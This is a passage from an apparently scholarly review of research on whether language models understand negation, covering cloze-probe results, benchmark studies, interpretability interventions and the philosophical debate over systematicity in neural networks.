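Their own test starts from two affirmative sentences, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___". For each model they kept only combinations of name, profession and verb for which the model repeated the verb, so the repetition rate starts at 100%. They then added a negation to either sentence or to both, which gives four patterns that differ only in negation. The score is the fall in repetition:

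$$\text{drop} = 100 - \text{percentage of items in which the model repeats the verb}$$

A model that understands negation should repeat the verb much less often when one sentence is negative, because repeating it then contradicts the context. When both sentences are negative, repetition is natural again, so the drop should be small. A further control adds "very" instead of "not". The model repeats the verb in every item before the sentence is changed, so any change can only lower the repetition rate, and the "very" items show how much of the drop comes from adding any word at all. Each model was tested on more than 100,000 combinations.

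| Sentences | Drop expected | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes to smoke; isn't happy to ___ | large | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| doesn't like to smoke; is happy to ___ | large | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| doesn't like to smoke; isn't happy to ___ | small | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| likes to smoke; is very happy to ___ | small | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

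BERT-base almost always repeated the forbidden verb, and "very" changed its answer far more often than "not" did. BERT-large passed the basic test, with a drop of 44.7 when the second sentence was negative, but failed the control because "very" caused a similar drop of 42.9. RoBERTa-base responded clearly to a negation in the first sentence, but hardly more to "not" in the second sentence than to "very".

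Only RoBERTa-large roughly met the criteria. Its drops for a single negation exceeded its drop for "very" by 39 and 57 points. However, it still predicted the forbidden verb in 35% and 17% of those items, and its drop of 43.5 points under double negation was too high. The double-negation drop is not strictly an error rate, because someone who doesn't like to smoke may also be unhappy to do something else.

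A drop is evidence of understanding only if the model takes "she" to be Jessica. To check this, Kletz and colleagues used a name in both sentences. When the names were the same, RoBERTa-large's drop after a negation in the first sentence was 64.1. When the second name belonged to someone else, the drop was 1.9 if the two people were of the same gender and 10.8 if they were not. RoBERTa-large evidently linked the dislike to the right person. RoBERTa-base's drop was only 12.6 even with the same name, which casts doubt on its earlier success.

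The test itself is imperfect because "happy to" can mean "willing to", and people are sometimes willing to do things they don't like. Repeating the verb is therefore unlikely but possible, so a model that understood negation could score somewhat below 100. This effect is too small to explain BERT-base's drops of 1.2 and 3.6.

### Larger test sets

Ettinger's simple test used only 18 nouns, and Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, suspected that such a small set had distorted the results. They made one set of 770 sentence pairs from a template and lists of category members, and another of 750 pairs that GPT-3 wrote and they cleaned by hand. They tested 22 models on top-5 accuracy for the affirmative sentences and on sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding "not" changed the model's top prediction. The table gives the percentages for four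 of the models.

| Model | Accuracy: 18 pairs | Accuracy: template | Accuracy: GPT-3 set | Sensitivity: 18 pairs | Sensitivity: template | Sensitivity: GPT-3 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 100 | 58.4 | 55.3 | 16.7 | 53.5 | 35.9 |
| BERT-large | 100 | 65.1 | 53.8 | 33.3 | 53.5 | 40.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.4 | 63.4 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| GPT-3 | 94.4 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

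Accuracy on affirmative sentences fell sharply, so the original nouns had made BERT seem to know categories better than it did. The new sentences were also hard for people, whose first answer matched the expected word only 58.5% of the time on the template set and 45.5% on the GPT-3 set. Sensitivity to negation rose for most models, and Shivagunde and colleagues conclude that models like BERT are highly sensitive to it and that small test sets may have skewed the earlier findings.

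#### What a power of 0.01 means

They support this with a calculation of statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. The original set had a power of 0.01 for telling the two best models apart by their accuracy on affirmative sentences, while the GPT-3 set had a power of 1.00. Several models had tied at 100% on the original set, which left almost no difference to detect. Making the set larger was not enough, since the template set had 770 pairs but a power of only 0.04.

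Low power is a reason to distrust a finding of "no difference" between two models, but not BERT's score of zero, which is very unlikely to have occurred by chance.

#### A changed answer can still be wrong

Shivagunde and colleagues did not measure how often the models preferred a true completion for the negated sentences, so high sensitivity is compatible with Ettinger's finding of 0% accuracy. For example, when Ettinger added "not" to a sentence about robins, BERT-large's top prediction changed from "bird" to "robin", which counts as sensitivity. But "A robin is not a robin" is false, and BERT-large still ranked "bird" above "tree", so it failed on accuracy. On the original 18 pairs, its top prediction changed six times even though it failed every negated comparison.

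A model can also complete negated sentences correctly without responding to the negation. Lialin and colleagues report that one version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, preferred the true completion in 27.8% of Ettinger's simple negated sentences, even though its top prediction almost never changed when "not" was added. It predicted "vegetable" for both "An ant is a ___" and "An ant is not a ___", so its second answer was true only because its first was wrong.

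The higher sensitivity on the larger sets may have little to do with negation. Models were less accurate on these sentences, and when no word is clearly the most probable, adding any word changes the top prediction more easily. Shivagunde and colleagues did not test a control word such as "very". In Kletz and colleagues' test, "very" changed BERT-large's answer 43% of the time, close to the 40 to 54% that "not" produced on the larger sets. The sentences in the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the similar rates are a reason to include such a control before treating changed answers as a response to negation.

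### Which of the early results still stand

The objection that a negated sentence has countless true completions weakens Kassner and Schütze's finding more than Ettinger's. This is because Kassner and Schütze counted how often a model's top prediction stayed the same after negation, without checking whether it made the negated sentence true, while Ettinger compared two fixed candidates.

How much the pragmatic objection matters depends on the model. On Ettinger's simple sentences, Lialin and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large preferred the true completion in 66.7% of affirmative cases and 33.3% of negated ones, as if it had ignored "not". Yet the same model responded to negation in most of Kletz and colleagues' items, so it would be wrong to conclude from Ettinger's sentences that it has no grasp of negation. Kletz and colleagues mention that stored facts such as "robins are birds" may override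 the effect of "not", which would be an example of the interference that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

That defence does not apply to BERT. BERT-base failed again when the context was natural and complete. BERT-large appeared to succeed, but the effect was no greater than that of "very". The early verdict on BERT therefore still holds, at least for the kinds of sentence researchers have tried.

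RoBERTa-large's partial success makes Kassner and Schütze's broader conclusion, that pretrained models largely do not learn the meaning of negation, harder to defend. RoBERTa-large learned by filling gaps in text, as BERT did, but from about ten times as much text and with several changes to the training procedure. Its results are evidence that gap-filling can teach a model something about "not" in ordinary English, even though BERT learned very little.

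## Negation in larger models: accuracy and internal mechanism

BERT failed all 18 of Ettinger's simple negated sentences, but it is a small model by later standards. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger models trained on more text learn what "not" does, using next-word models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters.

### Scale and instruction training

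One of their tests had 3,360 negated statements, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". Each came with a list of wrong completions, in this case "NSAID", "painkiller", "drug" and "medicine". The score, called the weighted hit rate, takes a model's *k* most probable words and measures how much of their combined probability belongs to words on the wrong list *W*:

$$\text{WHR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \, [w_i \in W]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i}$$

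Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of word *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the bracket is 1 if the word is on the list and 0 otherwise. If a model's top two words were "drug" at 30% and "vitamin" at 10%, and only "drug" were on the list, the rate would be 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Lower rates are better.

Among the GPT-Neo models, the rate rose with size, so the smallest did best. The rate was 0.083 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 0.172 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, did slightly worse than GPT-3, at 0.195.

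The measure favours weak models, though. A model that has learned little about ibuprofen will rarely produce "painkiller" whether or not the prompt contains "isn't", and any irrelevant word it produces instead counts as a success. Some of the apparent decline with size may therefore come from larger models having more facts to repeat. A fairer test would count only the facts each model gets right without the negation.

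Five other test sets measure whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Three add "not" to existing sentence pairs. A fourth, NaN-NLI, negates only part of a sentence, as in "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had". The fifth, MoNLI, combines negation with category words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, told that the task involves negation |
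|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI with "not" | 33 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| MNLI with "not" | 33 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 |
| RTE with "not" | 50 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| NaN-NLI | 33 | 46.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| MoNLI | 50 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

Instruction training helped on every set except MoNLI, where negation reverses the direction of an inference. If a man owns a dog, he owns a mammal. But if he does not own a dog, he may still own a mammal, such as a cat. Truong and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT still inferred from "dog" to "mammal" after "not", and ChatGPT made this mistake when explaining one such item.

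They also point out that the instruction training data, which were not public, may have included similar tasks. ChatGPT did well when they tried it on a few of the hardest items, so they warn that their findings might not hold for newer models.

### Negated questions in 2026

Yoon and colleagues' October 2026 study includes newer models and counts only facts that the model gets right. Its 105,048 pairs of questions cover general facts, logic puzzles and pictures. For each pair in the test portion, Yoon and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

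1. They asked the original question, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and kept the pair only if the model answered correctly.
2. They separately asked the negated question, "What is not the capital of Spain?", and checked whether the answer had changed in meaning.
3. If it had changed, they checked whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as another city.

This avoids a problem in Kassner and Schütze's study, where repeating a wrong answer could make the negated sentence true. Here, a repeated answer is almost always an error. All figures in the table are percentages. Llama and OLMo were tested only on the four sets without pictures.

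| Model | Right on original question | Answer changed under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

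Among the three Gemma models, the larger ones now did better. But even the best model in the table repeated its original answer more than a third of the time.

The change rate may also overstate accuracy under negation, because Yoon and colleagues did not check whether the new answer to the negated question was correct. For example, if a person has two occupations and the model is asked which occupation the person does not have, switching from one to the other changes the answer but is still wrong.

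#### Could "Madrid" be a reasonable answer?

People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain. Someone who heard the question might assume the speaker had misspoken and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that each question was grammatical, had a clear meaning and negated the whole original statement, but they told the model doing most of the checking to ignore whether the question sounded natural. They did not have people answer the questions, so there is no human repetition rate for comparison.

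They found that models tended to repeat an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They take this as a sign that the models do not use their stored knowledge to work out which answer to exclude. But a listener who suspected that the negation was a slip might show the same pattern, because the more obvious the original answer, the more likely the speaker meant to ask for it. Comparing "not" with "by no means", which nobody says by accident, could separate these explanations, but the main results pool all four forms of negation.

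Another of their findings is harder to explain as helpfulness. Each model gave certain answers especially often to negated questions of a given type, and it was more likely to repeat its original answer if that answer was one of these. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 34% of such cases and in 53% of the others. This gap may be partly circular, since repeating an answer can itself make it one of the frequent ones.

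Yoon and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason step by step before answering. Such reasoning could make a large difference, judging by how well Claude Sonnet 5 did on a harder test.

### Better results when the meaning of "not" is clear

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave models sets of rules in which the meaning of "not" affects the answer. In a simple case, *e* is true if *f* is not true, and *f* is true if *e* is not true. Either *e* or *f* can be true, but not both. Whether a model should then say that *e* is true depends on the reading of negation that the prompt specifies:

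- If one consistent solution is enough, the answer is yes.
- If *e* must be true in every consistent solution, the answer is no.
- On a reading that allows a third value, the answer is undetermined.

The main test used 120 larger rule sets, each under four readings. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Bao and colleagues describe as reasoning models, answered every question correctly. When the researchers put the rules in different orders, Sonnet 5 still scored 99.7%. Llama 3 8B scored between 31% and 67%, depending on the reading.

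Claude Sonnet 5 can therefore apply "not" through a long chain of rules, so a general inability to handle negation cannot explain why it repeated about 40% of its answers in Yoon and colleagues' test. Unlike the questions in that test, Bao and colleagues' prompts define "not" exactly, give no reason to suspect a mistake and offer only a few possible answers. The two studies together do not show which of these differences matters most.

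Small changes in wording can have a very large effect. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on questions about what is probable or certain. In one item, the premise is that Savir must be at a party, and the question is either "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" or the same question with "not correct" instead of "incorrect". They counted "no" as the right answer to both.

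The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% on those with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so on the questions with "not", the models were consistently choosing the answer the researchers counted as wrong.

In English, though, "Is it not correct that ...?" often invites agreement, and a person who agreed would say "yes". On that reading, many of the supposed errors are correct answers. Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity. "What is not the capital of Spain?" does not invite agreement in the same way, but here too it would help to know how people answer the question as worded.

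### The right shift but the wrong answer

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used sentences that are less likely to look like slips, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" and "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:". It tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters, all without instruction training. It paired each of the 648 negated prompts with an affirmative one and compared two fixed answers, such as "frog" and "dog".

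They compared the answers by their logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. For a prompt *P*, let

$$D(P) = s_{\text{frog}} - s_{\text{dog}}$$

The model is right on the affirmative prompt if *D* is above zero and on the negated prompt if *D* is below zero. Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity to negation as the share of pairs in which *D* is lower for the negated prompt than for the affirmative one. This measure is stricter than counting any change in the top prediction, because *D* must shift in the right direction.

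The following logits are invented:

| Prompt | frog | dog | *D* | Odds of "frog" over "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a ___ | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 403 to 1 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___ | 10.0 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 |

The odds are *e<sup>D</sup>*. Negation divides them by 90, so this pair counts as a success for sensitivity. But "frog" is still the more probable answer, so the model fails on accuracy.

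The real models often behaved like this. The last column gives their accuracy on negated prompts after an intervention described below. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Shift in the right direction | Negated accuracy, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
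| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral 0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The result did not depend on the particular pair of words. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and wrong answers for each prompt, accuracy under negation was 53 to 64%, and the shift was in the right direction at least 97% of the time.

A shift in the right direction is still weak evidence of understanding. The affirmative prompts contain "indeed", which may make "frog" more likely, and almost any other word in its place might weaken the association between "amphibian" and "frog". In Kletz and colleagues' test, adding "very" changed BERT-large's answers almost as often as adding "not" did. Zhou and colleagues found that the logits of the real answers shifted more than those of randomly chosen answer words. This rules out a general drift in the logits,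 but a control word in the prompt would better test whether "not" has a special effect.

Accuracy of about 50% could also mean that the models were guessing. To check, Zhou and colleagues looked at versions of OLMo 2 saved during training. Accuracy under negation fell sharply early on, then rose and levelled off. This suggests that the model first learned to give the associated word and later learned something that partly counteracts that tendency.

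### Disabling late attention layers

All six models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer adds to a running vector at every position. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. A word's final logit is roughly the sum of what all these parts contribute, so one layer can add more to the logit for "dog" while a later layer adds more to the logit for "frog".

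Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in the later layers was promoting the associated word. They tested this with a causal intervention:

1. They chose a layer, such as layer 17 of the 32 in Llama 3.1.
2. From that layer on, they let attention draw only on the current position and on a marker at the start of the text, which carries no useful information.
3. They left the rest of the model running and checked which answer now had the higher logit.
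4. They repeated this from different starting layers and reported the best result for each model.

The restriction is fairly mild, because those two positions already received 64 to 80% of the attention from the end of the prompt. It stops late attention from bringing in information from words such as "amphibian".

Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, by about 17 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and 21 in Mistral, while accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal. The late layers evidently contributed to the wrong answers, as Zhou and colleagues had suspected.

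The reported gains are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. They also used only 162 different questions, each in four wordings, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of up to about four points. The gains of 15 to 21 points in four of the models are too large to dismiss for this reason, but the gains of about eight points in the two Qwen models are less certain.

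The intervention raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%, whereas randomly disrupting the models' preferences would have brought it towards 50%. Something earlier in the network must therefore favour the correct answer. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, however.

### Building "not gas" or suppressing "gas"

A network could complete "A substance that is not a gas is a ___" in at least two ways. It could build a representation of "not gas" that favours words such as "solid", or it could represent substances in general and suppress the gases. Zhou and colleagues call these *construction* and *suppression*.

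They looked for both in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Disabling attention around layer 14 of Llama sharply reduced accuracy, so attention there matters for getting negated prompts right. They then applied the model's final scoring step directly to the output of each middle attention layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which words it promoted or suppressed. For "not a gas", the promoted words included "solid", and for "not in Asia" they included "America".

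A separate language model judged the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers. In more than 80% of the examples, it found at least one word related to "not Y" in at least one layer. Among the most suppressed words, it found words related to Y itself in just over 30% of the examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both methods, but mainly construction.

The comparison between 80% and 30% is less informative than it looks, because far more words are compatible with "not biodegradable" than are closely related to "biodegradable". The judging model's instructions even listed "Remaining" and "commercial" as possible evidence for "not biodegradable". With 90 words to search, some matches would occur by chance. Running the same search on affirmative prompts would show how many, but Zhou and colleagues do not report this control. Clear examples, such as "solid" for "not a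 gas", are still hard to explain if the model only weakens an association.

#### Suppressing "Madrid" and favouring "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues give a different account, based mainly on Gemma 3 12B. They first studied cases in which the model successfully avoided its original answer, and found three changes under negation:

- Some attention heads, which are separate units within an attention layer, drew less on words such as "Spain". This weakened the retrieval of "Madrid".
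- Other heads drew more on words such as "the capital of", which supported city names in general.
- Certain MLP neurons changed the model's preference among cities, for example towards "Paris".

The researchers tested these parts by restoring their activity to what it had been without the negation. When they restored five heads and 256 neurons, the model returned to its original answer in 56% of the cases it had previously got right. The changes in activity caused by the negation therefore help cause the new answer.

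The neurons tended to promote similar alternatives within a category even when the model had to exclude different answers. This usually works, but it fails when the promoted alternative is itself the answer to exclude. For example, "Paris" is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of ...?" for every country except France.

Suppression can also be too weak. In one important head, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. When Yoon and colleagues strengthened the changes that negation normally produces, the model repeated its answer in only 58% of the 606 cases where it had previously done so. Changing the same number of randomly chosen parts had almost no effect.

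Most of this improvement came from the neurons. Strengthening the heads' part alone reduced repetition only to 95%. Besides promoting alternatives, the neurons also suppressed the original answer. In a separate test on successful cases, doubling their response to negation made the original answer nearly 4,000 times less probable and the alternative about three times less probable, so the alternative became more likely relative to the original.

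It is less clear why the models fail more often when they are confident. Yoon and colleagues found no sign, in any of the four models they examined, that these heads supported the original answer more strongly in failures than in successes. This is evidence against the explanation that the heads retrieve "Madrid" too strongly for suppression to overcome when the models are confident.

#### Do the two accounts conflict?

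The difference in task probably explains much of the disagreement. "Not a gas" suggests "solid" or "liquid", and "not near the ocean" suggests "inland", so a model can build a useful representation of what remains. "Not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities with little else in common, so a model has little to represent, and an easy way to answer is to name a city it already tends to predict.

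Zhou and colleagues used models without instruction training and looked for related words in the middle attention layers, whereas Yoon and colleagues used models with instruction training and concentrated on what happens after the effect of "not" has reached the end of the prompt. Both teams still found an important step at about the same depth in their versions of Llama 3.1. Zhou and colleagues located it around layer 14, and Yoon and colleagues found that removing the average effect of negation worked best at layer 13.

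The two papers' explanations of failure are also compatible. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to late attention layers that promote the associated word, and Yoon and colleagues to a correction that is too weak or favours the wrong candidate. A correction can be too weak because later layers raise the wrong answer's logit. Applying both sets of interventions to the same model and prompts would show how much each problem contributes.

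### Is this partial understanding?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that low accuracy can hide more capable mechanisms inside a model. They have good evidence, at least for the open models they studied, that a model can have a working process for negation and still answer wrongly. Negation changes the models' preferences in the right direction on many subjects. Disabling certain middle layers makes the models worse at handling negation, and disabling later ones makes them better. This is stronger evidence than a probing classifier could give, because it shows that the models use the information.

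People's early brain responses to a negated sentence can also follow word associations, even when people then judge the sentence correctly. If a person under time pressure completed "A robin is not a ___" with "bird", we would call it a performance error rather than conclude that the person lacked the concept of negation. A model whose late layers override a correct intermediate result might deserve the same interpretation.

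A training experiment provides some further support. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on one set of factual questions, requiring a larger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer. On five other sets, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%, and the model's other abilities changed little. The training apparently only strengthened an ability the model already had.

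After training, however, a model can score well on most negated questions by learning a few safe answers, without identifying what each question excludes. Ordinary training on examples of alternative answers produced a similar improvement, but the model came to rely on a small set of answers. When the original answer was also the model's top answer under negation, the share of answers that changed fell from 34% to 19% with this training, but rose to 40% with Yoon and colleagues' own method.

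The argument against partial understanding is that "not" reverses the truth of a statement rather than just making it less likely. In the invented example, the odds of "frog" fell from 403:1 to 4.5:1, which would be a sensible response to "An animal that may be an amphibian is a ___". A person who took "not" to mean "perhaps" would have the wrong concept, even though their answers would shift in the right direction. This objection would be convincing if the sensitivity scores were the only evidence. It is weaker where the middle layers promote "solid" for "not a gas", because "perhaps a gas" gives no reason to promote "solid".

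Critics can also ask why part of the network should get credit when the whole network gives the wrong answer. The late attention layers help choose the word, whereas a calculator with a broken display may still add correctly because the display plays no part in the addition. Zhou and colleagues could disable these layers at the right point because they already knew the correct answers. The model doesn't have those answers, and in normal use it completes "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

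"Partial understanding" is a fair description of these open models if it means that some of their computation handles negation correctly but does not reliably control the answer. It would be too generous to say that they understand "not" and occasionally slip, because they got about half of the negated prompts wrong and their errors followed word associations. That description fits Claude Sonnet 5 better, because its perfect score on Bao and colleagues' rules shows that it can use negation accurately over many steps. Its repeated answers to Yoon and colleagues' questions therefore more likely reflect how it interpreted them or whether it reasoned first.

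## Systematicity and why it is hard to test

Claude Sonnet 5 applied "not" correctly through long chains of rules, yet when researchers negated simple factual questions, it gave the same answer about 40% of the time. Systematicity means that the ability to use a concept in one setting brings with it the ability to use it in structurally related settings. People's abilities are usually systematic, so if a person showed the same pattern, we would look for a special reason. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can be systematic.

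### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

The argument goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".
2. Symbolic structure explains this. If a mind has separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a rule for combining them, then whatever lets it form one of these thoughts also lets it form the other.
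3. Nothing about being a neural network guarantees it. A network may represent both thoughts, but someone could equally well build one that represents only the first.
4. So symbolic structure explains systematicity, and neural networks as such do not.

The conclusion is about explanation and leaves open what a network can do. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, for instance by carrying out the operations of a symbolic system. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language whose only sentences are *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*, where *a* and *b* are names and *R* is a relation. A speaker could use all four by storing them as a list. But if every speaker had exactly these four sentences, the list would not explain why nobody had only three, whereas an analysis of the sentences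 into two names and a relation would.

A language model could likewise store "a robin is a bird" and "robins are birds" as two unrelated facts. It would pass a test of both, but only because its training data happened to contain both.

### A symbolic machine with gaps

Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, objects that symbolic theories do not meet this standard of explanation either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, set out the main example. A machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loving, hating and fearing. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reversed sentences. The machine has symbolic structure, because each sentence's meaning depends on its parts and their arrangement. Yet it can represent John's loving Mary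 but not Mary's loving John.

A defender of symbolic theories can add a rule that any name may fill any position. Aizawa compares such additions to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky, and Ptolemy could explain this by stipulating that they stay in line with it, but the rest of his theory would have worked equally well without that stipulation. In Copernicus's system, with the Sun at the centre, the fact follows from the arrangement of the orbits. The philosopher Robert Hadley had argued that symbolic and network theories can both explain systematicity, given suitable additions. Aizawa replies that the additions are arbitrary in both cases.

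Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the symbolic view by saying that symbolic systems are systematic "by default". A symbolic system can have gaps, but only if its designer writes a more complicated rule. This reply is reasonable if simplicity counts in favour of an explanation. Aizawa calls his book a partial vindication of the symbolic view in its last chapter, *Putting Matters in Perspective*, because the view explains some systematic relations that its rivals do not. The objection therefore weakens the second premise without refuting it.

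Systematicity also matters when studying a language model's internal states. Finding a state that represents "bird" would not show that the model can combine that concept freely with others. The state might have an effect in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

### Behaviour, representation and kinds of transfer

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties that researchers often treat as one. A model has *behavioural systematicity* if it answers correctly across related settings. It has *representational systematicity* if its internal states consist of reusable parts that contribute in much the same way wherever they occur. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations, but most tests of neural networks measure behaviour.

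Ravichander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation. *Syntagmatic generalisation* is transfer across sentence forms, as when a model that completes "A robin is a ___" also completes "Robins are ___". *Paradigmatic generalisation* is transfer to new items, as when a classifier that has learned from robins and trout recognises the category of an unfamiliar noun. A model could have either without the other. A model that had memorised a list of birds might answer in any sentence form but fail on a bird missing from the list. Another model might be able to sort any new noun, but only in one sentence form.

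Hadley proposed three degrees of systematicity in 1994, defined by how far a test sentence departs from the training sentences. In the examples below, the training text includes "A robin saw a trout", "A trout saw a heron" and "A heron saw a robin". It also mentions wrens, but only as the ones that see.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations in which every word keeps to a position it has had before | A trout saw a robin |
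| Quasi | The same inside embedded clauses, if simple sentences have shown each word in that position | Ann knows that a trout saw a robin |
| Strong | Words in positions they never had in training | A robin saw a wren |

Hadley considered strong systematicity closest to what people have. Vegner and colleagues conclude that many well-known tests require only weak or quasi-systematicity, so a high score on them is little evidence of strong systematicity.

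### A network trained to be systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, set out to answer the 1988 challenge by experiment. They trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million parameters, on 100,000 miniature languages. For each one, the network received up to 14 example instructions with their outputs, and then had to carry out new instructions. The instructions used invented words, and the outputs were rows of coloured circles. In one such language:

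- "dax" means red, and "lug" means blue;
- "dax fep" means red red red, because "fep" repeats the colour before it three times;
- "dax kiki lug" means blue red, because "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it.

The words and rules changed from one language to the next, so the network could not succeed by memorising what "dax" meant. It had to learn to work out each language from a few examples, which is why the method is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

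Twenty-five people learned one of these languages from 14 examples and then answered ten new instructions. The network took the same test.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the output was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated word by word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in the first row is partly a product of the training. Lake and Baroni wanted to imitate people, so they mixed human-like errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them. More impressively, their most systematic network got every item right when they took its most probable answer each time, although unlike the people, it had first trained on 100,000 languages.

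Lake and Baroni also stated that their method does not automatically cover kinds of generalisation that the network has not practised. On two standard tests, versions of the network got no items right when the output had to be longer than in training or the sentence structure was new.

#### Small departures from the training rules

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had held back to check the network. If we ignore which word or colour went with which rule, 179 of them used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The network might therefore need only to fit new labels to familiar patterns to succeed on these languages. Even so, on the language where it did worst, it answered only 41% of the queries correctly and confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

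Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the language from the human experiment and changed the queries. One query, with English words for the rules, was "red surround blue after blue thrice", where the right answer is three blues followed by red blue red. The network got this query right for only 46% of the ways of assigning words and colours, although it could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which differs only in its first word. Accuracy should not have depended on which colour the network had to generalise to, but it was 62% for green and 16% for yellow. The network could learn a word that repeats a colour between two and eight times, as in its training, but not one that repeats it nine times or leaves it as it is.

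These results come from the version of the network that learned without human-like errors, so imitating people cannot explain them. Some of the errors on the "surround" query are excusable, because about a quarter of the answers fit another way of grouping the words.

The most damaging result is in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the 2025 one. The researchers used one rule that reverses the order of its two arguments and another that keeps it. The examples showed both rules and both ways of combining them in pairs. The researchers then asked for three applications in a row and, separately, for the two steps that make up the same query.

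| Rules in the query | Both steps right when asked separately | Whole query right |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse, keep, reverse | 98.8% | 0% |
| Keep, reverse, keep | 100% | 2.6% |

In the first case, the network usually answered as if all three rules were "reverse". In a comparable failure with categories, a model would label "robins are birds" and "birds are animals" as true but "robins are animals" as false.

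Lake and Baroni's stated limits cover the network's failure to repeat a colour nine times, which it had never practised, but not this failure, where the rules and sequence lengths were all within the training range.

Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Lake suggested in correspondence that they shuffle the examples, in case the fixed order was unusually difficult. Shuffling raised accuracy on the "surround" query from 46% to 64%. The network could therefore do better than the first figure indicated, but a learner that had extracted the rules should not depend on the order of the examples.

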